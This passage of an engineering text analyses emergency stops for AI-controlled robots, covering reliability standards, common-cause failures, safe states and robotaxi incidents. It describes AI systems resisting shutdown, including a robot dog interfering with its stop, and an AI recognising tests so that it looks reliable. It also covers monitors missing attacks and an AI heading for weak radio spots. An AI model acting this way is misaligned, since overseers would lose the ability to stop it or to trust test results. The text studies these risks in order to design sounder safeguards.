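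Better wiring doesn't prevent the AI from persuading people to leave it running. With an ordinary stop button, the AI only needs to persuade someone to do nothing, which is usually easy. A dead man's handle stops the robot when released, so the AI would have to persuade someone to keep holding it. Few warehouses would pay an employee to hold a handle for a whole patrol, but it would be reasonable for the few minutes when the robot works next to people. A cheaper protection is to give several people remotes and let any of them stop the robot without asking the others, so that the AI has to persuade all of them.

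A wire that the AI can't touch may still break, so the chance of failure has to be calculated separately from whether the switch is independent of the AI.

### Whether a stop has to recognise danger

Two mathematical results seem to support a much more pessimistic view, that no kill switch for a capable AI could ever work. One concerns viruses, which are programs that infect other programs. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved that no program can correctly tell every virus from every harmless program. The proof takes only a few steps and is part of the work he later published as *Computer Viruses* (1987).

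Suppose a perfect virus detector exists, called D. Cohen then writes a program that runs D on its own code and does the opposite of what D predicts. If D reports a virus, the program infects nothing, so it is not a virus and D is wrong. If D reports that the program is harmless, the program infects other programs, and D is wrong again. Therefore, no detector can be right about every program.

Any particular virus can be caught by some detector, even though no detector catches them all. Cohen suggested that users might accept a detector that misses some viruses and raises some false alarms. Antivirus companies sell such detectors, which are useful despite the theorem.

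*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) applies similar reasoning to AI. It starts from the halting problem. Alan Turing showed that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will finish or run for ever. "Halting" here means that a calculation ends, which is unrelated to whether anyone can shut down a machine.

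Suppose a perfect harm-checker exists that can correctly determine whether running any given program would harm people. Take any program T and build a larger program that first runs T in isolation and then, if T finishes, harms somebody. The larger program is harmful exactly when T finishes, so the harm-checker could solve the halting problem by examining it. Nothing can solve the halting problem, so there is no perfect harm-checker. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program, and conclude that nobody can guarantee its containment.

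This conclusion depends on how Alfonseca and colleagues define containment. They call a machine containable if some control strategy prevents it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. Without the second condition, anyone could contain a machine by never running it. The theorem rules out a filter that blocks every harmful action and no harmless ones. Alfonseca and colleagues also acknowledge that people use phones every day without proof that the software is safe, but they doubt that the same practical confidence would extend to a superintelligence.

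Path (c) contains no filter, so pressing the remote opens the circuit and cuts torque to the motors whether the running program is harmless, harmful or impossible to classify. Cohen's program defeats the detector by learning its verdict and then doing the opposite, but an AI that learns the button is down can't respond by moving the robot, because the motors have no torque. So neither proof gives any reason to think that the stop will fail. An AI might still interfere with the stop beforehand, and engineers can assess that risk by examining, part by part, what the AI can reach.

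Engineers can examine the safety controller especially well. Alfonseca and colleagues note that formal verification, which means proving that a program behaves as required, works for highly restricted programs and is already used for tasks such as train scheduling. They rule it out for a superintelligence, which is far too general. A simple safety controller is restricted enough to verify, however complicated the AI is.

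The two results do apply to an automatic monitor that is supposed to stop an AI exactly when it is about to do harm. Such a monitor can't be perfect, and existing ones fall well short of any mathematical limit. Axios reports that in Anthropic's tests of its own monitoring, the monitor missed 20 of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight in all ten. OpenAI's procedure adds a human delay, because staff have 30 minutes after an alert to establish that it was a false alarm before they have to pause the activity. That may be quick enough for software agents, but the warehouse robot could walk more than 2 kilometres in half an hour.

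A robot's safety system often doesn't need to judge what the AI intends. A distance sensor wired to the safety controller can stop the legs whenever anything comes within a metre. The robot will stop for trolleys as well as children, so its patrol will take longer.

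## How reliability is measured, and what resistance does to the numbers

A stop is reliable if it works when somebody needs it. *Reliability and Safety Analysis* (Lundteigen, 2026), a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, gives the standard definition, which covers performance over a set period "under given conditions". Those conditions don't normally include a machine that resists being stopped.

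### Failures per demand and per hour

Engineers use "demand" to mean an occasion when someone needs a stop. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that the stop fails when needed. If the warehouse needs a stop once a year and the stop's probability of failure on demand is 1 in 200, it will fail about once in 200 years.

This measure suits safeguards that people need less than once a year. For those used more often, engineers count dangerous failures per hour, as Lundteigen (2026) explains in *Functional Safety*. Engineers class a failure as dangerous if it leaves the stop unable to work, and as safe if it only halts the robot unnecessarily.

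Two standards turn these figures into grades. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). ISO 13849, which covers machinery, has five performance levels, whose limits appear in Keyence's *PL (Performance Level)*, a guide from a sensor manufacturer. The hourly bands line up as follows:

| Dangerous failures per hour | Performance level | Integrity level | Failures per demand at that integrity level |
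|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | a | None | None |
| 3 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | b | SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| 1 in 1 million to 3 in 1 million | c | SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | d | SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | e | SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | None | SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

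Level d allows at most one failure in a million hours, or about one in 114 years of continuous running. Railway signalling often has to reach SIL 4, but some industries consider that level unrealistic. A grade applies to the whole chain from the button to the motor, so an excellent safety controller doesn't make up for a poor radio receiver.

### What the grades leave out

The numbers mainly describe chance faults, such as a contact that wears out. Design mistakes are harder to put a rate on, so the standards also set rules for how engineers design, check and maintain the system, and these rules get stricter at each higher level. ISO also expects designers to consider how people might misuse a machine. But the definition of a performance level, as quoted by the safety-switch maker IDEC, applies only "under foreseeable conditions". These include a worker pressing the wrong button. The standards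 were not written with robots that rewrite their safety controllers' settings in mind.

IEC 61508 allows for a control system whose malfunction creates a demand, which a separate safety system must respond to. Engineers estimate how often accidents will happen by multiplying the rate of demands by the probability that the safety system fails. This works only if the safety system's failures are unrelated to the demands. An AI that resists shutdown can create the need for a stop and, at the same time, make the stop less likely to work.

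The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, which is still current, does not permit AI inside the safety system itself. Lundteigen explains that training data specify an AI's behaviour only implicitly, and engineers can't review a trained model as they would review ordinary code. Engineers can still fit a plain relay to a robot that an AI controls. Some are trying to bring AI closer to the safety system. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*, use a language model to translate written safety rules into fixed checks, which then run in parallel on two separate processors. They are aiming for performance level d. Even if they reach it, the grade will be a poor measure of a robot's judgement. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of robot safety, classes unsafe decisions under "behavioral safety", separately from the component failures that the older standards address.

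### Two channels and a robot that resists

Suppose path (c), the warehouse robot's wireless stop, has two channels. Each has its own receiver, safety controller and connection to the drives, and either can cut the torque. Each channel fails once in 1,000 demands. If their failures were unrelated, both would fail once in a million demands (0.001 × 0.001).

In practice, a leaking roof might soak both receivers, or both controllers might run the same faulty firmware. These are common-cause failures, in which one event disables several supposedly separate safeguards at once. Engineers often estimate them with a beta factor, the fraction of each channel's failures that comes from a shared cause. Lecture notes from NTNU, Lundteigen's university, split the failure rate into a shared part and an independent part. With a beta factor of 5 per cent, the calculation is:

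- Both channels fail from a shared cause: 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005
- Both happen to fail separately: (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0000009

The stop therefore fails about 5 times in 100,000, and almost all of those failures come from a cause that affects both channels. Adding the second channel cuts the failure rate by a factor of about 20, whereas multiplying the two channels' failure rates would give a factor of 1,000.

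Suppose the robot resists 1 stop in 100 and, when it does, defeats both channels 1 time in 10. Resistance then adds 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 1 failure in 1,000 demands, about twenty times as many as all other causes combined. The resistance figures are illustrative, and nobody knows the true ones.

| Design and assumptions | Failures per million demands |
|---|---|
| One channel, chance faults only | 1,000 |
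| Two channels, unrelated faults | 1 |
| Two channels, 5% common-cause | 51 |
| One channel, robot resists 1 in 100 and wins 1 in 10 | 1,999 |
| Two channels, 5% common-cause, same resistance | 1,051 |
| Three channels, 5% common-cause, same resistance | 1,050 |
| Two channels, 5% common-cause, robot resists 1 in 100 but wins only 1 in 1,000 | 61 |

On the numbers alone, resistance lowers the two-channel stop from the SIL 4 band to SIL 2, making it slightly less reliable than a single-channel stop on a robot that never resists. Making the two existing channels harder to defeat prevents almost a thousand failures per million, while adding a third channel prevents one.

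The result depends heavily on the invented figures. If the robot still defeats 1 in 10 of the stops it resists, but resists fewer than about 1 stop in 2,000, chance faults cause more failed stops than resistance does. Measured rates of resistance in language models vary too widely to show which is the larger problem.

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, defend assigning probabilities to deliberate behaviour, which some engineers would object to. An attacker may know exactly what he is doing, but the system's owner doesn't know when the next successful attack will come. A probability expresses that uncertainty, and even a rough one can show which of two designs is better. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) is more doubtful about the usual methods, because an AI system can discover and exploit previously unknown ways of failing, which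 changes the probability over time. Both points seem right. The table is good evidence that the warehouse should spend its money on protecting the two channels before buying a third, but it can't justify certifying any of these designs.

### Why two different stops are better than two copies

A second receiver helps against a broken wire because the same accident rarely breaks both wires. It helps much less against an AI that has learned how to disable the first receiver, since the same method works on the copy. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argue that each extra server adds work for an attacker who has to guess a separate password for each one, but adds almost none if all the servers share a hidden flaw.

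Their formula for two defences, A and B, is:

P(both fail) = Q_A × Q_B + covariance

Q_A and Q_B are the two defences' average chances of failure. The covariance measures how much the two tend to be weak against the same attacks. It is zero if their weaknesses are unrelated, positive if they overlap, and negative if each defence is strong where the other is weak.

Suppose the robot resists through software half the time and through movement the other half. Channel A has a programmable controller that accepts settings over the network, but it cuts torque when it loses the radio signal. Software attacks defeat it 90 per cent of the time and movement 10 per cent. Channel B uses relays that have no settings to change, but it lets the robot keep walking when the signal drops out. Software attacks defeat it 10 per cent of the time and movement 90 per cent. Each channel therefore fails half the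 time on average. Assume that the channels fail independently for a given type of attack.

| Pair | Both fail against software | Both fail against movement | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of A | 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% | 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% | 41% |
| One A and one B | 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% | 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% | 9% |

If the channels' weaknesses were unrelated, the robot would win 25 per cent of the time on average. The copies do worse than that and the mixed pair does better, although all the channels are equally good on their own. The gap widens if the robot can choose its method. Against two copies of A, it would always use software and win 81 per cent of the time. Against the mixed pair, it would win no more than 9 per cent of the time with either method.

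Nuclear plants already use different kinds of channel to trigger a safe shutdown, because identical channels may repeat the same design fault, as Popov, Strigini and Romanovsky note in *Choosing Effective Methods for Design Diversity*. But different designs can still share weaknesses. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, describe a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which separate teams wrote programs to the same requirements. Each program was very reliable, but two or more failed on the same test substantially more often than expected. Two different safety controllers on the warehouse network might share an administrator password. Independence is better than diversity where a designer can achieve it, because it puts a weakness out of the AI's reach instead of only reducing the harm it can cause.

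### Testing a stop 30,000 times

If a stop fails with probability *p*, the chance that it works *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For *p* = 1 in 10,000, this falls to 5 per cent when *n* is about 30,000. So it takes about 30,000 tests without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that a stop fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Daniels and Tudor reproduce a table from IEC 61508 that gives the same figure, and 46,000 for 99 per cent confidence. Showing that a stop is ten times more reliable takes ten times as many tests.

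Running 30,000 tests at one every five minutes, day and night, would take 104 days, and a category 0 stop would drop the robot in every test where it was standing. A good stop can also fail at least once in that many tests. The two-channel stop above, which fails 5 times in 100,000 without resistance, has only about a 22 per cent chance of completing all 30,000 without a failure.

Daniels and Tudor think engineers trust such tests too readily when software is involved. The arithmetic assumes that the chance of failure is the same on every run. Their example is a program that counts its own runs and produces a wrong answer when the counter overflows. It works 65,535 times and fails on the next run, so it would pass all of the 30,000 tests. The result also applies only to the version tested, on the same hardware and under the same conditions of use.

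*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) explains that assessors can reasonably treat tests as independent if demands are rare and the system effectively resets between them. A relay comes close to resetting this way, but a model that keeps a memory of earlier patrols does not.

An AI that recognises tests creates a worse problem. Leaving chance faults aside, the robot that defeats 1 real stop in 1,000 would fail about 30 times in 30,000 tests if it behaved the same way in them. If it recognised 99 tests in 100 and always complied in those, the expected number of failures would be 0.3, and the robot would have a 74 per cent chance of a perfect record. That record would seem to show a failure rate of no more than 1 in 10,000, when the true rate was ten times that.

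Current models may well be able to tell tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared models' internal activity on prompts from each. For every model, a simple classifier using this activity scored above 0.7 at separating the two, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. That doesn't show that the models act on the difference. Developers can check whether a model mentions being tested, but the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a new language model, cautions that a model's silence is no evidence that it is unaware.

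The warehouse could make its tests harder for the AI to recognise by having staff press the stop at random during ordinary patrols. At ten presses a day per robot, one robot would need more than eight years to reach 30,000 presses, while a fleet of 100 would need a month. Recognition matters much less for a stop whose wiring the AI can't affect, because the relay opens whether or not the AI detects the test. Repeated tests of such a stop can measure how often it fails by chance.

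### Resistance in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It can combine test results with an inspection of the wiring, so it suits a stop that has to withstand both chance faults and resistance. AI developers have begun to write safety cases for their models, but *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that they have loosened the term's meaning. In established practice, a safety case shows that the system meets a limit set by a risk analysis, such as a SIL, but developers' versions often have no such limit.

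Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro argues that the model cannot cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a three-month review of that case by six outside reviewers. They had no access to any calculation of the failures that would remain, and they disputed the premise that severe harm requires great stealth. In 2012 a faulty software update caused the trading firm Knight Capital to send millions of orders in 45 minutes and lose more than $460 million, with no deception involved. A robot could also defeat a stop openly and still hurt someone before anyone responded.

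Resistance to shutdown is hard to quantify. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that engineers can't quantify new kinds of AI failure as they do failures in control systems. Recent proposals therefore tend to address resistance in the safety argument but leave it out of the reliability calculation. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) treats an AI agent's interference with its own safety assessment as a route to harm, and recommends that the safety case address how much to trust evidence that the agent helped produce. For example, if the warehouse robot's AI writes the log of its monthly stop tests, the log alone shouldn't count as proof that the stop works.

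A cautious assessor could assume that the robot always resists, rather than guess how often it does. Total failures would then stay below 1 in 10,000 demands only if the robot defeated the two-channel stop less than once in about 20,000 attempts. No realistic test programme could establish that rate for an AI that keeps finding new methods, so the assessor would have to show from the design that the AI has no way to interfere with either channel.

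## When stopping a machine is itself dangerous

A stop that an AI cannot interfere with may still injure somebody. When path (c) cuts the torque to the warehouse robot's legs, the 50 kg robot falls and could land on someone. Switching off the power does not bring every machine to a safe state, in which it no longer endangers anyone.

### What counts as safe for each machine

The easiest machine to stop safely is a robot arm bolted to a factory floor. The floor holds it up, and its brakes clamp the joints when the power goes off. Other machines need more than brakes, and even a bolted arm may be carrying something heavy. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report from a study group of the engineering association IEEE, cites guidance that a power loss should not make a robot drop its load.

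| Machine | If somebody simply cuts the power | Safer way to end up | What has to keep working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolted-down arm | Brakes hold the joints | Braked, with the power off | Brakes |
| Walking humanoid | Falls over | Sitting, kneeling or lying down | Motors, balance sensors and control software, for a second or two |
| Car in traffic | Coasts, then blocks a lane | Parked out of the traffic | Steering, brakes, cameras and driving software |
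| Drone over a crowd | Falls on the crowd | On clear ground | Rotors, battery and navigation |
| Surgical robot | Instruments stay inside the patient | Still, until the surgical team takes the instruments out | Brakes and a trained team |

If a drone's motors stop 50 metres up, it hits the ground at about 31 metres per second (√(2 × 9.81 × 50)), ignoring air resistance. Hovering avoids the fall only until the battery runs out. A surgical robot that freezes is safe only while the patient also keeps still.

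### How a humanoid falls

If a walking humanoid's motors lose torque, its knees fold and it collapses. Its centre of mass keeps moving outside the area under its feet, so its software has to measure the lean many times a second and correct it by pushing with the ankles or taking a step. A table stays up without power because its centre of mass is always above the area between its legs.

Locking the joints with brakes doesn't help. The robot then becomes a "standing pendulum", in the words of RPTU's *AI-SafeHumanRobot*, a German university's description of a research project on humanoid safety. The average humanoid in Prather and Keller's survey is 163 cm tall and weighs 66 kg. Suppose its joints lock while it is leaning 2 degrees, and treat it as a stiff, uniform rod that pivots at the feet:

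- After one second, the lean has grown to about 20 degrees.
- After about a second and a half, the robot hits the floor.
- Its head is then moving at √(3 × 9.81 × 1.63) ≈ 6.9 metres per second, or 25 km/h.

A category 0 stop cuts a machine's power at once. If the machine then fell, a bystander would have about a second to notice and get out of the way. In Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, Nathan Bivans, chief technology officer of the robot-safety company FORT Robotics, argues that such a stop may therefore be more dangerous than whatever prompted it. Bivans sells safety systems, but his argument is consistent with the physics.

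A humanoid can kneel, sit or curl up before its power goes off. Four-legged robots already do something similar. For example, Spot's software stop can be set to lower the body before cutting motor power. Rainbow Robotics' red button damps the joints, which is less useful for a humanoid because it slows the joints' movement without keeping the robot balanced.

Prather and Keller's group sorts robots on a scale by what they do after an emergency stop, a fault or a power loss, as an example of how a future standard might classify them.

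| Level | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts power to everything at once |
| 1 | Applies brakes to take energy out of the movement |
| 2 | Curls up, whatever is around it |
| 3 | Looks around, then moves to a safe state as quickly and safely as it can |
| 4 | Always moves in such a way that a power loss would not endanger anyone nearby |

Higher levels stop the robot more gently but not necessarily more reliably. At level 3, the robot needs working cameras and must correctly interpret what they show when something has already gone wrong. Curling up at level 2 requires neither, so a much simpler computer can control it. A level 4 robot needs nothing at the moment of the stop because it is already leaning away from people. But this depends on its control software having kept it in that position, and an AI resisting shutdown could instead stand where a power cut would drop the robot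 on someone.

### The missing standard

Existing safety standards assume a robot that doesn't fall over when it stops. In a proposal for a new standard, BSI, the British standards body, says that the rules for industrial robots leave out the risks of moving around, those for driverless trucks exclude balancing machines, and those for personal care robots don't cover factories. At a trade show in 2025, Melonee Wise, then chief product officer of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, complained that the industry lacked even "that easy big red button" that brings a robot to a stop, according to Tech Briefs (2025).

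The new standard, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. ISS's *ISO/WD 25785-1*, an entry in the Serbian standards catalogue, records a working draft in June 2025. In March 2026, DIN, the German standards body, began a project to adopt the standard. ISO lists it as a committee draft under review. The draft still has to go through a wider enquiry and a vote, so its requirements may change.

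The standard explicitly includes four-legged robots, so it would cover the warehouse robot. It would not cover a humanoid in a shop or a home, because it applies only to workplaces that keep the public out. It also excludes road vehicles, aircraft and medical robots. A second part, on fitting the robots it covers into a workplace, is to follow.

Prather and Keller advise standards bodies to agree on stability tests and then set minimum scores for each kind of work. In the meantime, they want companies to keep gaining experience with humanoids near people. They also suggest soft surfaces, airbags and overhead gantries, which would reduce the harm from a fall without relying on software. For example, they describe a zone around the robot with a radius equal to its height, adjusted for its speed. When a person enters, the robot plants both feet and shifts its posture so that any fall would be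 away from them. For the average humanoid, the zone would be 3.3 metres across and fill many warehouse aisles from rack to rack, so the robot would spend much of a busy shift standing still.

The usual reliability grades don't fit this problem well. They are based on dangerous failures per hour, which is a sensible measure for a relay, but Prather and Keller point out that whether a robot falls depends on what it is doing and on the floor beneath it. It may fall even though every component is working.

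### The Cruise robotaxi

The safe state for an automated car is called the "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that leaves as little risk of a crash as possible. On 2 October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, stopped in San Francisco and then caused serious harm by moving again towards a better stopping place.

In October 2023, a human driver struck a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard but hit her and stopped with her underneath. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, which triggered a programmed response to pull over and clear the lane. The car started moving again and dragged her about 6 metres, at up to roughly 12 km/h, before making its final stop. She survived with severe injuries. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and in November Cruise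 recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would remain stopped after a crash of this kind.

The car didn't resist being stopped, and pulling over is usually sensible after a minor collision. The problem was that the car relied on its own assessment of what it had hit to decide whether to stay or move. A crude rule to stay still after any collision would have prevented it from dragging the woman.

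### Robotaxis that stopped and stayed

Staying still can also be dangerous. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes.

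Waymo gave few figures at first. At a January meeting with the California Public Utilities Commission, the company acknowledged a "small number of instances" of cars obstructing first responders, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that by a city hearing in March, officials had Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. One car can stop several times, so the number of cars was probably lower than the authority's wording suggests.

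The cars' caution seems to have caused the jam. Waymo programs them to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025), but a car sometimes requests a "confirmation check" before crossing. This works when one signal fails, but much less well when thousands fail at once. Mobile networks can fail at the same time, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes. Waymo says its cars handled 7,000 dark signals successfully that day, and it has promised a software update.

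Apollo Go robotaxis, run by the Chinese company Baidu, stopped on main roads in Wuhan on 31 March 2026. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese news article, puts the number at 80 to 100 and describes several rear-end crashes and passengers stuck on an elevated road for almost two hours. Police reported no injuries. The article attributes the stoppage to a lost connection to Baidu's servers, which triggered a rule to stop on the spot. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. Police gave a preliminary finding of "system failure", and Baidu had still not published the cause by September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

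China suspended robotaxi authorisations for several months after such incidents and resumed them in July (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*). A draft compulsory national standard would require a car that loses its connection to handle the situation with its onboard systems instead of leaving it to remote staff. This is a sensible response to Wuhan, although the car's software would have to handle more situations correctly.

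Waymo's cars have kept stalling. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens sat in traffic in San Francisco, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Several more stalled in flooded streets in November. Waymo's own data show far fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers have, as Maxwell notes in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (2026). But a car that is safe on its own can become a hazard when a hundred others stop for the same reason, because together they block the road.

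A fleet can be stopped without freezing every car where it is. On 17 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard" after recent incidents (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo then paused freeway driving across the US. An order like this keeps cars off the freeway without leaving any stationary in a fast lane, but it takes far too long to stop a car that is about to hit somebody.

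### Gentle stops rely on more parts

The Cruise car should have stayed where it was, and the cars in San Francisco and Wuhan should have moved. A relay can't detect the difference, but software can if its sensors work and it interprets their data correctly. The stop then depends on the system that may be faulty or resisting shutdown.

Legged robots have the same problem on a smaller scale. An immediate power cut needs only the button, the safety controller and the drives. A controlled descent also needs joint sensors, a balance sensor, a program that can lower the body, and power until the robot reaches the floor. If the robot's main computer runs that program, an AI with access to the computer can disrupt the descent or keep the robot walking.

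A sensible answer is to give the robot a limited time to lower itself. Pressing the stop starts a timer in the safety controller, which cuts the torque when the time is up, whether or not the robot has finished sitting down. Many industrial drives already offer this kind of timed stop, and it meets the existing definition of a category 1 stop. In a stronger version, the safety controller also takes over the legs during the descent, so the AI cannot control how the robot uses the time.

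For the warehouse robot, a two-second limit would be reasonable if sitting down takes 1.5 seconds. At full speed, it could walk 2.6 metres in that time. Suppose that in 1,000 emergency stops, somebody is close enough for the robot to fall on them 100 times, and in another 300 somebody is within those 2.6 metres. Cutting power immediately endangers someone in 100 stops. Sitting down properly endangers nobody, but if the robot fails to sit and keeps walking until the two seconds run out, someone is at risk in all 400.

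We assume that ordinary faults spoil 1 descent in 100 and that a resisting AI with access blocks 3 in 10. The second rate comes from only ten trials, in which Palisade's real robot dog interfered with its shutdown three times.

| Type of stop | Stops that endanger someone, ordinary faults only | The same, with a resisting AI |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate power cut | 100 | 100 |
| Main computer lowers the robot, power cut after 2 seconds | 4 | 123 |
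| Safety controller lowers the robot, power cut after 2 seconds | 4 | 4 |

With these invented figures, a descent run by the main computer is much better than a drop as long as it fails less than a quarter of the time. Against an AI that resists as often as the robot dog did, the same descent is slightly worse than a drop. Having the safety controller run the descent avoids this choice, provided the AI can't reach that controller. The timer matters in both designs, because without it a failed descent would leave the robot walking until somebody pulled out the battery.

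### What a separate descent controller costs

A safety controller becomes more like the computer it is supposed to overrule as it takes on more functions. One that only opens a circuit can be built from a handful of relays. One that lowers a legged robot to the ground needs its own joint readings, a direct line to every leg motor, and backup power in case the main battery fails. It also needs a program that somebody has to verify, and intruders can tamper with a programmable safety controller, as they did in the Triton attack.

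Some proposals go far in that direction. RPTU's project aims to run AI models that interpret camera images on a dedicated safety computer, and to certify that computer to SIL 3. This is still a goal, and the current edition of IEC 61508 doesn't permit AI inside a safety system. Bivans wants safety to become a "networked utility", in which robots check in with a site-wide controller and slow down as an area gets crowded. This could prevent many emergency stops, but it would be a mistake to replace the final power cut with it, because the stop would again depend on a network that an AI or an intruder might reach.

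If the time limit before the power cut is too short, the robot falls halfway through sitting down, and if it is too long, a robot still under the AI's control has time to hurt someone. No limit makes a power cut safe for a drone in the air or a humanoid carrying a patient. A drone needs a backup such as a parachute, and a humanoid that can't be stopped without dropping someone probably shouldn't be carrying them.

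The inspection robot is a much easier case. It has four feet and a low body, so on a level floor its safety controller can fold the legs in a fixed sequence, without using cameras or judging its surroundings. This is level 2 on Prather and Keller's scale. The warehouse could change path (c) so that pressing the remote, or losing its signal, makes the safety controller take over the legs, lower the body and cut the torque after two seconds. As the power goes off, the drives could also connect each motor's windings together. A turning motor would then generate a current that opposes its own movement, so a robot that hadn't finished sitting down would sink instead of dropping.

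Stairs remain a problem, because a fixed folding sequence could tip the robot over the edge. The warehouse should keep people off any staircase the robot is using, or keep the robot off the stairs. It should not add a second button for a "hard" stop, since an emergency stop must not require anyone to weigh the consequences before pressing it.

The robot will sometimes stop in an awkward place, as the robotaxis did. If it loses its signal behind the racking and sits down in front of a fire exit, it blocks the exit until somebody moves it. Two people can carry the 50 kg robot, but they should take the battery out before lifting it.

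## Stopping machines at a distance

Someone has to be in or near the building to use the warehouse robot's two hardware stops, the wireless remote and the battery latch. At night the building may be empty, and a company with robots in 200 warehouses can't keep a technician beside every robot. Owners, manufacturers and armed forces therefore want to stop machines from much further away.

### What a remote stop needs

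A stop command sent from another city needs an address to go to, a working link to the machine, and a receiver on the machine that carries out the command.

As with the warehouse's own stops, a well-protected safety controller should receive the stop order, not a program that the AI can disable. But an order sent from another city also has to pass through the owner's server, the internet and a mobile network. Any of these may be down, and an intruder in any of them might block or forge the order.

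The part of the robot that receives a remote stop order also has to check who sent it. A red button should work for anyone within reach, because a stranger who presses it stops only one machine. A remote stop that accepted orders from anyone would let a stranger abroad halt every robot a company owns. A remote stop should therefore require a digital signature. This adds a way to fail that a red button doesn't have, because the robot rejects a genuine order if the owner has lost the signing key or let a certificate expire.

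A robot with a serial number is easy to target with a shutdown command, but the AI that runs it may not be. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on RAND exercises about an AI that had taken control of robots, drones, and water and power systems. One of the main needs that emerged was to identify who or what was behind the attack, because otherwise nobody can tell which servers to cut off.

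### When the link goes down

A stop command can't reach the machine when the link is down, so the machine keeps running. With a keep-alive signal, the machine runs only while it receives the signal, so losing the link stops it even when no one wants it to.

Suppose steel racking interrupts the warehouse robot's radio link 20 times during eight hours of patrols: 12 times for 2 seconds, 6 times for 10 seconds and twice for 102 seconds. The link is down for 1 per cent of the time. The owner has to decide how long the robot should wait for the signal to return before it stops.

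| Time without a signal before the robot stops | Needless stops a day | Furthest it can walk before the stop begins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 20 | 1.3 m |
| 5 seconds | 8 | 6.5 m |
| 30 seconds | 2 | 39 m |
| No limit (stop command only) | 0 | 133 m |

If emergencies came at random moments, a plain stop command would be late in 1 emergency out of 100, which some owners might accept. But an AI that resists shutdown can head for the places where the link is worst. A one-second limit keeps it from exploiting those places, but if each reset takes five minutes, staff will spend 100 minutes a day on resets. They will soon ask for a longer limit or find a way to switch the keep-alive off, much as somebody at the Saudi plant left the controllers' keys in the wrong position. Extra radio transmitters would be better than a longer limit, because they shorten the dropouts without letting the robot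 walk further.

Some machines work where extra transmitters aren't practical. A robot inspecting a flooded tunnel may have no link for most of the job, so a keep-alive would strand it where nobody can fetch it. Soldiers have an even better reason to reject keep-alives, because an enemy can trigger the stop by jamming the radio, without a password or any knowledge of the machine's software. If the jamming covers the last two kilometres before a target, every drone with a short keep-alive stops two kilometres short of it.

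One compromise is to give the machine permission to run for a limited time. The tunnel robot's safety controller could start a 40-minute timer at the entrance and cut the motors when it runs out, so the robot has to be out of the tunnel by then. Neither jamming nor the operator can trigger this stop early, so the machine may keep running for up to the full permitted time after people want it stopped.

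### Weapons that carry on without a link

Like the drone in Colonel Hamilton's story, some real weapons can operate without contact with their operators. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes several. Even after losing the data link, earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 could pursue a target that an operator had selected. The small drones that Ukraine sent against airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025 could adjust their flight paths after losing the pilot's signal. Russia's V2U, first deployed in February 2025, works in areas where radio control is impossible and can reportedly choose its own target.

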